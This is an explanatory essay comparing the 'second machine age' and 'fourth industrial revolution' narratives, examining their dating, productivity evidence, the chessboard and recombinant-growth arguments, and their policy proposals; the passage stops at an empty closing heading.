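# The second machine age and the fourth industrial revolution: what the two narratives claim and how the claims have fared

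## Two books and the numbering of industrial revolutions

"The second machine age" and "the fourth industrial revolution" are two names for how computers, robots and related technologies have changed the economy in recent decades. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), popularised the first name with a book in 2014. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the second with a magazine article in December 2015 and a book a month later. The Forum, based in Geneva, brings business and political leaders together each winter in Davos, Switzerland.

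Both names compare the present to the Industrial Revolution, but they divide the past 250 years differently. The division determines which decades of evidence are relevant to which claim.

### From a short book on jobs to a Davos theme

In 2011 Brynjolfsson directed the MIT Center for Digital Business and McAfee was a principal research scientist there, according to *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment* in MIT Sloan Management Review. On 17 October of that year they released *Race Against the Machine*, which the New York Journal of Books' review lists at 54 pages. The United States was still recovering from a deep recession, and their summary of the book three months later, also titled *Race Against The Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012), began with the economy's failure to put people back to work. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that the New York Times had called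 the book's alarmed tone a departure for the pair.

In the same year the term *Industrie 4.0*, the name for a German programme to network the machines in factories, first appeared at the Hannover Fair, an industrial trade show. According to *Industrie 4.0*, a page by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, a working group gave Chancellor Angela Merkel its recommendations at the fair on 8 April 2013, and three industry associations set up a coordinating body the next day. The academy describes the goal as a transition to the "fourth industrial age", so this numbering was in use in Germany well before Schwab's article.

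W. W. Norton published *The Second Machine Age* in 2014. It was broader and more optimistic than its predecessor and became a New York Times best seller. Schwab's article appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 12 December 2015. The Forum announced his book on 15 January 2016, and *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (World Economic Forum, 2016) linked it to that year's Davos theme, "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

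Schwab's position helps explain why the phrase spread so widely. He had run the Forum for more than four decades, he based the book on its projects and meetings, and the Forum published it. Philbeck and Davis (2019), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, wrote that people had since applied the term to nearly everything from social norms to international relations. Schwab headed the Forum until April 2025, when he resigned as chairman and left its board (World Economic Forum, 2025).

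### Four revolutions or two ages

There is no official list of industrial revolutions, but the one Schwab gives in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) is close to the one most people learn. He dates the first from about 1760 to around 1840, when the steam engine and the railways brought in mechanical production. The second ran from the late nineteenth century into the early twentieth, when electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third began in the 1960s with mainframe computers, followed by personal computers in the 1970s and 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

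There is little dispute about the first three revolutions, but the fourth is contested. Schwab wrote that it "began at the turn of this century" and identified it with a mobile internet, small and cheap sensors, and artificial intelligence and machine learning. He knew that some academics and professionals saw these developments as a continuation of the computer revolution, but he disagreed because of the speed, breadth and reach of the change.

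His book dates the start to around 2000, but a few weeks earlier his article, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Schwab, 2015), had placed the world "on the brink" of the revolution, which, taken literally, implies a start around 2015. The book's date is more useful because it is explicit. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review of the book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Finance & Development, similarly has the computer revolution running through the 1990s.

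*The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014) divides the history of machines into two ages, the first when steam and its descendants multiplied physical power, and the second, now under way, in which computers are doing the same for mental power. In a set of lecture slides, *The Second Wave of the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson (2016) distinguishes power systems, which move or transform things, from control systems, which decide where and how. He counts steam, the internal combustion engine and electricity as power systems, and computers, software, big data and machine intelligence as control systems. The lecture's title describes another wave within the same age, where Schwab would have spoken of a new revolution.

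The words themselves invite confusion here. Some economic historians use "the machine age" for the decades around 1900, the period of electricity and the motor car. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention this in a footnote and call that period the Second Industrial Revolution instead. Their *first* machine age therefore contains the *second* industrial revolution, and the second machine age has nothing to do with it. Side by side, the two counts look like this:

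| Technologies and dates (Schwab's) | Counting revolutions | Counting machine ages |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, railways, mechanised production: about 1760 to 1840 | First | First |
| Electricity, assembly line, mass production: late 19th to early 20th century | Second | First |
| Mainframes, personal computers, internet: 1960s to 1990s | Third | Second |
| Mobile internet, cheap sensors, machine learning: from about 2000 | Fourth | Second |

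Schwab glossed over the difference shown in the lower half of the table. He cited Brynjolfsson and McAfee as having given the name "second machine age" to the period he was describing, as though the two labels covered the same years. The periods overlap, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave no start date and made no break around 2000. They argued that businesses had been buying computers for more than half a century, that the machines had needed that time to mature, and that the effects were only now arriving in "full force". Their list of what the technologies of the second machine age had already achieved included the World Wide Web, invented in 1989, and the big company-wide computer systems of the 1990s.

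The difference in dates affects how well each account fits the productivity statistics, even before their causes are considered. American output per hour grew quickly from the mid-1990s until about 2005 and more slowly afterwards. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could claim the fast years as an early result of the second machine age. On Schwab's dates, much of the fast growth belongs to the previous revolution, and the slow years fall entirely within the new one.

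Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological change, rejects the split into two long periods. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), she interprets the present as the turning point of a fifth revolution, that of information and communication technology.

### The measures

Economists use the term *general purpose technology* for the kind of technology that could drive an industrial revolution, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and gives rise to further inventions. In their 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples and semiconductors and computers as likely modern ones.

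The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, fails the test of spread because, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe, it transformed one industry and did little outside it, whereas steam power went from factories to railways to ships. Data storage is an example of improvement. By Schwab's figures, the price of storing one gigabyte for a year fell in twenty years from more than $10,000 to less than three cents. Gene sequencing is an example of one technology making another possible, since it depends on computing power. The Human Genome Project took over ten years and cost $2.7 billion, but by 2016 a laboratory could sequence a genome in a few hours for under $1,000.

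Few economists doubt that computing passes all three tests, but they agree less on whether it is one technology or several. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count information and communication technology as one, on a par with electricity. *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), from the US National Science Board, lists semiconductors, digital technology and the internet separately. Splitting computing up this way leaves room for another revolution in what would otherwise look like one long computer age.

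*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, an average American in the early 2010s needed eleven hours to produce what took forty in 1950. Output per hour had therefore risen to a little over three and a half times its 1950 level, or by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 35 years, compared with about 70 years at 1 per cent.

*Labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Suppose an economy earns 100 and pays workers 60, a labour share of 60 per cent. If output per hour rises by a fifth, pay rises by a tenth and hours stay the same, workers receive 66 out of 120. Their share has fallen to 55 per cent, although every one of them may be better off. A falling labour share is therefore evidence about who gains from growth, but not, by itself, about whether wages fell.

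*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the growth in output that remains after economists have subtracted what extra labour and extra capital can explain. They weight each input by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose the labour share stays at 60 per cent while hours grow by 1 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and output by 3 per cent. Extra hours then account for 0.6 percentage points of output growth and extra capital for 1.6, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8 per cent. Labour productivity rises by 2 per cent, the difference between output growth and hours growth. More than half of that gain comes from giving each worker more equipment.

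Economists often read growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as a sign of technical progress, but it is the output growth left over after counting labour and capital, so it includes the effects of anything nobody measured. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on economic growth, showed how large this remainder was. Computers make the problem worse because much of the spending that goes with them is hard to count as capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that a firm may have to spend up to nine dollars on software, training and reorganisation for every dollar of hardware.

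*Diffusion* is the passage of a technology from a first working example to ordinary use. The world had about 700 million mobile phone subscriptions in 2000, fewer than 30 per cent of them in developing countries. By 2012 it had more than six billion, over 75 per cent of them in developing countries. The developing world had gone from some 200 million subscriptions to at least 4.5 billion in twelve years. (Subscriptions are not people, since one person can hold several.)

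Claims about how fast a technology spreads depend heavily on what their author counts. Schwab writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet crossed the globe in less than a decade. In the same passage he says that 4 billion people, more than half of humanity, lacked internet access. Both statements can be true, because a technology can reach a country long before most of its inhabitants use it. But a revolution in how people live and work requires most people to use the technology, and by that standard the internet's spread was less than half complete about 25 years after the Web began.

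### Testing the authors on their own ground

It is fairer to judge both books by the examples, forecasts and measures their authors chose than by the success or failure of a single gadget.

The two books' examples overlap. In the opening chapter of *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount how, while researching the book, they rode in a driverless car, watched a computer beat teams of students at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, taught an industrial robot a task by guiding its wrist, and handled a 3D-printed metal bowl. Schwab's "physical" technologies include autonomous vehicles, advanced robots and 3D printing, and both books present Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion, as a promising aid to doctors. What became of these machines is therefore limited evidence about both accounts. Authors write about what impressed them, so some of their examples are likely to disappoint, and one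 disappointment cannot settle an argument about a whole era.

Forecasts with dates are a harder test. Schwab took his from a Forum survey, published in September 2015, in which more than 800 executives and experts judged whether each of 21 "tipping points" would come by 2025. His appendix discusses two more that the survey had not asked about, designer babies and brain technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were vaguer about timing. MIT's page about *The Second Machine Age* quotes a prediction that "our children will be living" in a fundamentally different world less than a century from now.

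Schwab singled out growth, largely through productivity, and employment as the two most important economic effects. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also emphasized productivity, along with the widening gaps between people who gain from technology and people who do not.

This report also covers Germany, because Schwab counted its networked factories as part of his revolution, and South Africa, because its government adopted "fourth industrial revolution" as a guide to national policy. Checking a forecast about driverless cars can't show whether the phrase is a good guide to policy.

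## Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument in The Second Machine Age

Brynjolfsson and McAfee build their case on a chart by the historian Ian Morris, who scored the development of human societies over thousands of years. The score combines energy use per person, the size of the largest city, military strength and information technology. It stays low for most of history, then starts to rise almost vertically a little over two centuries ago. They credit this rise to the steam engine, and above all to James Watt, whose improvements between 1765 and 1776 more than tripled the share of coal's energy that an engine could use. If computers are now doing for mental power what steam did for muscle power, the chart should bend upward again.

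The second half of the book is largely about a problem with the comparison to steam. Steam engines supplied power, but people still had to direct them, so steam raised the value of drivers, mechanics and clerks even as it destroyed other jobs. Digital machines can do some of the directing, so they may not require such workers.

### The inflection point

In a passage printed in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Brynjolfsson and McAfee announce an inflection point, "a point where the curve starts to bend a lot". Their claim about timing is fairly modest. They wrote that computers were still improving, but that the main building blocks were now in place for digital technology to matter as much as steam had. Steam had taken similarly long to develop. Thomas Newcomen's first engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but the first railway to run entirely on steam between two cities did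 not open until 1830.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee give three properties of digital technology to explain why the bend should come now. Its power grows exponentially, it turns information into a form people can copy almost for free, and it supplies parts that inventors can combine.

### The chessboard

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and he expected that to continue for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Brynjolfsson and McAfee use eighteen months, a common figure for computing power in general.

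They then borrow a story from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The man who devised chess asks his emperor for rice, with one grain on the first square of the board and double the previous amount on each square after that. The first half of the board requires about four billion grains, the crop of a large field. The whole board requires more than eighteen quintillion, a heap bigger than Mount Everest. Kurzweil uses the story to show that steady doubling looks manageable for a long time and then overwhelms anyone who has not calculated where it leads.

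On a slide from one of his lectures, McAfee calculates that computing reached the second half of the chessboard in 2006 (1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006). The starting point, 1958, is the year in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first tracked information technology as a category of business investment. Thirty-two doublings at eighteen months each take 48 years and bring the count to the thirty-third square, the first in the second half of the board.

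The answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. Every month added to the doubling time moves the date by 32 months.

| Starting year | Doubling time | Second half begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 1990 |
| 1958 | 18 months | 2006 |
| 1958 | 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 2022 |
| 1965 | 18 months | 2013 |

Moore's two doubling times put the turning point 32 years apart, in 1990, before the World Wide Web reached the public, and in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the calculation "a fun little exercise" and acknowledge that a reader could argue with both the start and the doubling time. They say they include it because it shows how far exponential growth exceeds what people intuitively expect.

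That is a fair use of the story, but the story also wrongly suggests that the second half of the board differs in kind from the first. The thirty-third square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, as does every other square. The fifth, for example, holds 16 grains and the first four hold 15. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months grows by about 59 per cent a year in both 1960 and 2006. The 2006 date for the halfway point depends on a chessboard having 64 squares, and the same calculation for the 100-square board used in international draughts gives 2033. An exponential curve also has no inflection point in the mathematical sense, a point where the direction of its bend changes. The S-shaped curve that many technologies follow does have one, where growth begins to slow.

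Computing did slow in at least one respect. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* reports that the speed at which a single processor core runs standard test programs rose by about 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, doubling every twenty months. From 2015 to 2018 it rose by about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles speed every twenty years. Chip designers kept total computing power growing by running many processors side by side and building specialised chips, especially for graphics. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected something like this. They describe Moore's law as an achievement of engineers who repeatedly found ways round physical limits, not as a law of nature.

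### Thresholds

The part of the chessboard idea that remains is that uses of computers have fixed requirements. A phone that gives directions has to find a route in seconds, on a battery, at a price ordinary people will pay. Steadily improving chips bring no usable product until they meet those requirements, and then a market suddenly appears.

The best illustration in *The Second Machine Age* compares a supercomputer with a games console. The US government's ASCI Red, built to simulate nuclear explosions, cost $55 million, filled most of a tennis court and by 1997 could perform 1.8 trillion calculations a second. Nine years later, Sony's PlayStation 3 matched that speed for about $500.

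Moore's law explains only part of that fall in price. Doubling every eighteen months for nine years gives six doublings, or a factor of 64, which would have cut the price of an ASCI Red to about $860,000. The actual fall was 110,000-fold. Most of the difference comes from comparing the development cost of a one-off machine with the shop price of a mass-produced one. The two speeds aren't directly comparable either, since Sony's was a theoretical peak that came mostly from the graphics chip. Still, a family could now buy a kind of computing that only a weapons laboratory had been able to afford, and the book's argument depends on thresholds of this sort.

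Thresholds also make the claim of acceleration testable, at least in principle. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a task that needs a thousand times today's power comes within reach after about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and a task that needs two thousand times today's power follows eighteen months later. If useful tasks are spread evenly along the scale, with one at a hundred units of computing, another at two hundred and another at three hundred, each doubling brings in twice as many new tasks as the last, and progress accelerates. But if tasks are spread evenly by order of magnitude, with as many between one hundred and one thousand units as between one thousand and ten thousand, each doubling brings in the same number, and progress is steady. The chessboard analogy does not show which distribution is correct. Brynjolfsson and McAfee offer striking cases from the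 years just before they wrote, including Google's driverless car and IBM's Watson, but nobody has counted how many tasks become possible at each level of computing power.

### Copying

Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones gives the opening bars of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an example, since any number of people can play them at once. Cars and airline seats are rival.

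Ideas were non-rival long before computers, but computers made them cheaper to pass on. A printed novel is a non-rival text on rival paper, so each additional reader used to require printing and shipping another copy. Another copy of a digital file costs almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrow a formula from the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, that information is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce.

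Digitisation also produces data as a by-product, which any number of people can use at once. Brynjolfsson and Lynn Wu, for instance, used the number of housing-related Google searches to forecast house sales in American states, and their forecasts were 23.6 per cent more accurate than those of the National Association of Realtors.

In a competitive market, price tends towards the cost of making one more unit. Copying software or a song costs almost nothing, so a producer can't recover the original expense of writing or recording it except through copyright, advertising or a dominant position in the market. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only partly fit this pattern. Copying one is cheap, but every answer it generates takes time on expensive chips, so serving another customer costs money.

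### Combining

Brynjolfsson and McAfee use the third property to answer economists such as Robert Gordon, who argue that the great inventions are behind us. Gordon likens an invention to a fruit that people pick once. Brynjolfsson and McAfee see inventions as building blocks, which remain available after use and make further inventions possible. They call this *recombinant innovation*.

Their example from biology is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a stretch of DNA millions of times. Kary Mullis thought of it on a night drive in California and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Only the sequence of steps was new, and he recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had first suspected an illusion because biochemists had already carried out every step. Their digital example is Waze, a navigation app that uses the position and speed of its users' phones to work out where traffic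 is slow and route other drivers around it. Waze combined satellite positioning, phones, data connections and social networks, none of which it had invented. Google bought the company for about $1 billion in 2013.

For theory the authors turn to Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, who compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. In the simplest form of the model, researchers combine ideas in pairs. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and some fraction of the pairs that nobody has yet tried will yield a new idea:

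new ideas = success rate × (pairs possible now − pairs already tried)

If one pair of ideas in nine produces a new idea, ten ideas, which make 45 pairs, yield five new ones, for a total of 15. Fifteen ideas make 105 pairs, of which 60 are new, and these yield about seven more ideas. Over five rounds, the number of ideas grows from 10 to 15, 22, 36, 80 and then 361. The growth rate rises from about 50 percent in the early rounds to about 350 percent in the last, whereas in exponential growth it would stay constant.

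Weitzman did not conclude that growth will explode, because somebody has to test the pairs. If the laboratories in this example can test a thousand pairs per round, they have spare capacity at first. By the time there are 361 ideas, nearly 62,000 untried pairs are waiting, and the laboratories produce about 111 new ideas per round however long the queue becomes. As an economy advances, the limit on its growth shifts from the number of ideas it has to the amount of testing it can pay for. In Weitzman's model, growth settles towards a steady rate that depends on how much of its income the economy spends on testing.

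Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept the limit and propose to loosen it by recruiting more testers through the internet. They cite a study of InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems their own staff could not solve. Karim Lakhani and Lars Bo Jeppesen examined 166 of these problems and found that outsiders had solved 49, often people whose expertise was far from the problem's field. When NASA wanted better warnings of solar particle storms, a retired radio engineer in New Hampshire supplied the winning method. These results are impressive, but the problems had already been stated clearly and came with a way of recognising the answer. Much of what a firm has to test is vaguer and costs more to try.

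It is also unclear how many of the combinations are any good. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, hearing one of these vast totals, asked "how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" In a later model, Jones takes Weitzman's near-infinite supply of combinations as given and lets researchers evaluate them at an ever faster pace. If outstanding combinations are rare enough, the result is ordinary exponential growth. The number of combinations can therefore explode while growth stays at the 2 per cent a year that rich countries were used to. Recombination answers the claim that inventors will run out of material, but it does not by itself support the claim that growth is about to speed up.

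### Bounty and spread

Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted from these properties that both *bounty* and *spread* would grow. Bounty is their word for more, better, cheaper and more varied goods, and spread means widening gaps between people in income, wealth and opportunity. Cheap copying contributes to both. It lets everyone use the best product, but it also lets that product's maker serve everyone, which leaves less for the makers of the second-best.

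Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe the winners and losers in three overlapping pairs. Skilled workers gain relative to less skilled ones, because computers take over routine tasks and make many analytical ones more valuable. The owners of capital gain relative to workers when machines substitute for labour. Superstars gain relative to everyone else. A bricklayer who lays 90 per cent as many bricks as the best one can expect about 90 per cent of the pay, because no single bricklayer can build every wall, but mapping software that is 90 per cent as good as the best may find no customers.

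Brynjolfsson and McAfee use photography as a prominent example. Instagram had about fifteen employees when it built an app that went on to attract 130 million users, and Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012 for around $1 billion. Kodak, which had at one time employed 145,300 people, had filed for bankruptcy a few months earlier. The example is a little unfair as a comparison of jobs, since Instagram relied on phones, networks and data centres that other companies employed many people to make and run, but it is more accurate about where the profits went.

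Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave two answers to the argument that a widening gap does no harm if everyone is becoming better off. First, they argued that many Americans were not becoming better off, though their evidence on incomes has since had a mixed reception. Second, they drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to argue that concentrated wealth turns into political power, which its holders can use to block the openness that growth depends on.

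In their 2012 summary of *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledged that it may seem paradoxical for faster progress to hurt the wages and jobs of millions. They identified the root cause as the early stages of a "Great Restructuring", rather than the recession or technological stagnation. *The Second Machine Age* (2014) explains how spread could go as far as lasting unemployment. The first mechanism depends on how customers respond to price. Suppose a machine doubles what each worker makes and the price halves. If customers buy twice as much, the industry needs as many workers as before, but if they buy only 50% more, it needs a quarter fewer. Displaced workers can move to other industries, as they mostly have since 1800, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee add two further conditions. Technology might change faster than people can retrain, or it might make some people's labour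 worth less than any wage they could live on.

### What they wanted governments to do

For the near term, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommended what they called the Econ 101 playbook, policies that most economists would already support. They argued that governments should pay teachers more and hold them more accountable, make it easier to start companies, do more to match workers with vacancies, fund basic research, repair roads and bridges, and admit more skilled immigrants. They also favored higher taxes on things society wants less of, such as pollution and traffic congestion, and on the very highest incomes.

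Hardly any of these proposals depend on the idea of a second machine age. A reader who rejected the chessboard argument could still support all of them, which makes them easy to defend but a weak test of the diagnosis.

Their long-term proposals follow more closely from the theory, since they address a world in which machines can do most of what ordinary workers do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee opposed any attempt to hold the technology back. They hesitated over a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, because they thought people need work for more than the money, and they quoted Voltaire's remark that work saves us from boredom, vice and need. They preferred Milton Friedman's *negative income tax*, under which the state tops up earnings below a threshold by a fraction of the shortfall. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, somebody who earns nothing receives $10,000.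 Somebody who earns $10,000 receives $5,000 and ends up with $15,000, so taking the job still pays. As a step towards this, they wanted a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, the existing American wage top-up for low earners. Ideas they presented as wilder included a national fund that would give every citizen a share in the ownership of capital, and a "made by humans" label for goods.

### How the authors changed their minds

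The advice to workers in The Second Machine Age has aged faster than the rest of the book. Brynjolfsson and McAfee told people to cultivate abilities that computers lacked: coming up with new ideas, recognising patterns in the broadest sense, and complex communication. Their model was freestyle chess, in which people and computers play as a team, and they described a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also wrote that nobody had yet seen software that could write good software, though they added that they had learned never to say never. Language models now routinely do so.

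Brynjolfsson soon made the first revision to the argument, describing a "second wave" in a 2016 lecture. According to Undark's *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson*, the speed of events had surprised even him and McAfee. In the first wave, programmers had to write down every step, which left out whatever people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a face. McAfee's slides sum up this difficulty with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's line "We know more than we can tell". In the second wave, machines learn such skills from examples. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used this distinction in their next book, in 2017, which divided the age into a first phase, when computers took over routine work such as payroll, and a second, when they began doing work that nobody had thought of as routine. This explains the turn better than the chessboard does, because it identifies something that changed.

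Brynjolfsson (2022) revised the book's economic argument in a *Daedalus* essay on what he called the "Turing Trap". The 2014 book had treated spread, its term for growing economic inequality, largely as a by-product of progress that governments could correct afterwards. The essay puts more weight on an earlier choice between building machines that imitate people and building machines that let people do new things. Brynjolfsson asks the reader to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. Productivity would have soared, and the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gain in living standards since then has come from things nobody could do before. Imitation also weakens workers' bargaining position, because employers can replace them, and shifts money and influence to whoever controls the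 machines.

Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, managers and governments all put too much emphasis on AI that imitates humans, and he gives American taxes as an example. If two firms each earned a profit of $1 billion with the help of AI, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, both would pay corporate tax, but only the first and its staff would also pay taxes on wages. The tax system therefore favours the firm without workers, and he wants it to treat the two alike.

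## Schwab's argument for a fourth industrial revolution

Brynjolfsson and McAfee described one long change and tried to explain why it was speeding up. Schwab, by contrast, had to show that a new revolution had begun while the computer revolution was still going on. He uses "revolution" to mean "abrupt and radical change", though he adds that on a historical scale the abruptness "may take years to unfold". He dates the start of the fourth revolution to about fifteen years before his book came out.

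### Three clusters and their fusion

Schwab sorts the technologies of the revolution into three clusters.

| Cluster | Main contents | One of Schwab's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Driverless vehicles, 3D printing, advanced robots, new materials | Graphene, a form of carbon some 200 times stronger than steel |
| Digital | Internet of things, blockchain (a shared record that a network of computers checks), platforms such as Uber | Sensors that let a company follow a parcel through its supply chain |
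| Biological | Gene sequencing, gene editing, synthetic biology (customising organisms by writing DNA) | Pigs with edited genes that could grow organs for human patients |

Schwab writes that the "fusion of these technologies" and their interaction across the three domains make this revolution "fundamentally different". His clearest example is bioprinting, in which a 3D printer builds living tissue. Researchers had already made skin, bone and heart tissue this way, and he expected them to combine printing with gene editing.

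Schwab also uses the idea of fusion much more loosely. Under a heading about combining the digital, physical and biological worlds, his main example is Uber, which joins a phone app to cars that drivers already own and has no biological component. Fusion in the strict sense was new in 2016 but rare, while the looser kind was already common and dated back at least to the 1970s, when hospitals began using CT scanners, which join a computer to an X-ray machine.

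Schwab says that all the technologies he describes rely on computing. That helps explain why they combine so readily, but one would also expect it if the third revolution, the computer revolution, were still under way. Schwab names artificial intelligence as one of the marks of the new era but, oddly, gives it no heading of its own in any of the clusters.

### Velocity

Schwab gives three reasons for thinking that this is more than a continuation of the third revolution: velocity, breadth and depth, and systems impact.

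Schwab uses "velocity" to mean that change now runs at "an exponential rather than linear pace", because the world is interconnected and each new technology helps people make better ones. This resembles recombinant innovation but leaves out Weitzman's point that somebody has to pay to test the combinations. Most of his evidence concerns digital companies and their products. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and by the end of 2015 there were as many as 2 billion smartphones. Facebook took six years to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, and Google took five.

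The contrast with a linear past is a mistake, as figures in Schwab's own sequel show. In that book, which the World Economic Forum (2018) published, he and his colleague Nicholas Davis wrote that the richest countries grew by about 0.2 per cent a year before 1750 and by 2 to 3 per cent by 1850. Steady percentage growth is exponential, so the first revolution raised an exponential rate at least tenfold. The fourth revolution would have to be raising the growth rate again for velocity to set it apart.

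But Schwab's own figures show that growth in American output per hour slowed from 2.6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007 to 1.3 per cent a year between 2007 and 2014. He calls this one of the great economic enigmas and offers two explanations: official statistics miss the value of free or very cheap digital services, and the gains from the newest technologies have not arrived yet. Either could be right, but he gives no date by which the gains should appear, so no number of slow years could count against his argument.

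Schwab's other evidence of speed is that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread in under a decade. By his own count, 4 billion people were still offline, which weakens the comparison. His chronology also puts the internet in the third revolution, so its quick spread is evidence that diffusion had sped up before the fourth began.

Later in the book, Schwab quotes a Forum report which found that digital networks were not "diffusing as fast as many people believe". Half the world's population had no mobile phone, and some 90 per cent of people in low-income countries were offline. Economists measure both how long a technology takes to reach a country and how heavily people there use it. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, put the average delay at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those since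 2000, which supports Schwab. They also found that developing economies use technologies only 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones.

### Breadth and depth

Schwab argues that the fourth industrial revolution is broad because many technologies are changing the economy, business, society and individuals at the same time. He considers it deep because these technologies change who we are as well as what we do and how we do it.

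Schwab relies on biology and studies of behaviour to argue for the revolution's depth. He expects gene editing in embryos to lead to designer babies. He also cites a University of Michigan team that in 2010 found empathy among American college students 40 per cent lower than two or three decades earlier, with most of the fall after 2000. The timing fits his dates for the revolution, but the survey scores do not show that phones or the internet caused the fall.

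Schwab's argument would be weaker if earlier revolutions were just as broad and deep, and the sequel contains some evidence that they were. Schwab and Davis date the telephone, radio, household electricity, the car, the aeroplane, new plastics and the process behind cheap fertiliser to the years from 1870 to 1930. They also say that each of the first three revolutions changed "how people saw themselves". If so, changing who we are does not set the fourth apart.

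Schwab cites an Oxford estimate that only 0.5 per cent of American workers had jobs in industries that did not exist in 2000. The comparable figures were about 8 per cent for the 1980s and 4.5 per cent for the 1990s. He takes the decline as a warning that the new technologies replace workers without creating enough new work, but it could equally mean that the years after 2000 were less revolutionary than the two decades before.

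### Systems impact

Schwab's last reason is that whole systems are changing, within and across countries, companies and industries. To illustrate the scale he compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014:

| | Detroit, 1990 | Silicon Valley, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
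| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |

Revenue per employee was about $208,000 in Detroit and $1.8 million in Silicon Valley, nearly nine times as much. Adjusting for the rise of about 80 per cent in American consumer prices between the two dates reduces the ratio to a little under five. Part of the remaining gap reflects outsourcing, since a company such as Apple pays other firms to assemble its phones and does not count their workers as its own. The gap is still large, and is good evidence that the most valuable companies had come to need far fewer direct employees.

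It is weaker evidence that entire systems had changed. The claim would fail if companies, schools and governments absorbed the new tools and carried on much as before, which was still possible in 2016. Business and government leaders all told Schwab they were struggling to transform their organisations. This made him optimistic, because it meant that most of the gains lay ahead, but it also meant that the transformation was largely a forecast.

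Systems impact also cannot show that a change is separate from the one before it. Railways, electricity and the car all reorganised whole systems, so such impact helps to show only that a change deserves to be called a revolution.

### How Schwab put the book together

Schwab wrote the book in less than three months, with many collaborators, to have it ready for the Forum's 2016 annual meeting. Much of the information came from Forum projects, and participants at Forum gatherings had discussed and challenged it. He chose which technologies to include with the help of Forum research and the Global Agenda Councils, its expert panels. The dated forecasts came from the Forum's survey. He also drew on his own conversations with leaders in business, government and civil society. He called the book "crowd-sourced" and credited it to the shared wisdom of the people the Forum brings together.

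This is a reasonable way to find out what well-placed people expected in 2015. But crowds judge best when their members form their views separately and have nothing to gain from the answer. Schwab's contributors attended the same meetings, and some ran technology companies. Those he thanks for interviews or correspondence include Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ken Hu of Huawei. Historians and economists are also better placed than executives to say whether the present differs in kind from the 1980s.

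He also thanks McAfee and Brynjolfsson for inspiring his ideas about the effects of innovation. From *The Second Machine Age* he takes the idea of an inflection point and the difficulty of predicting what computers will do next, and his passages on nearly free copying and the outsized rewards of a few "stars" are similar to theirs. His revolution is broader, since it includes materials, energy and biology in their own right. Brynjolfsson and McAfee try to explain why progress should accelerate, while Schwab mostly lists areas where it seems to be accelerating.

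Schwab's remedies also differ from those of Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who proposed specific policies such as a negative income tax. Schwab asks leaders to cultivate four kinds of intelligence: contextual, emotional, inspired and physical (which includes sleep and exercise). He also calls for shared "narratives" about the future and, above all, for cooperation between business, government and civil society, an idea he first proposed in a 1971 book.

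### Inevitable, but a matter of choice

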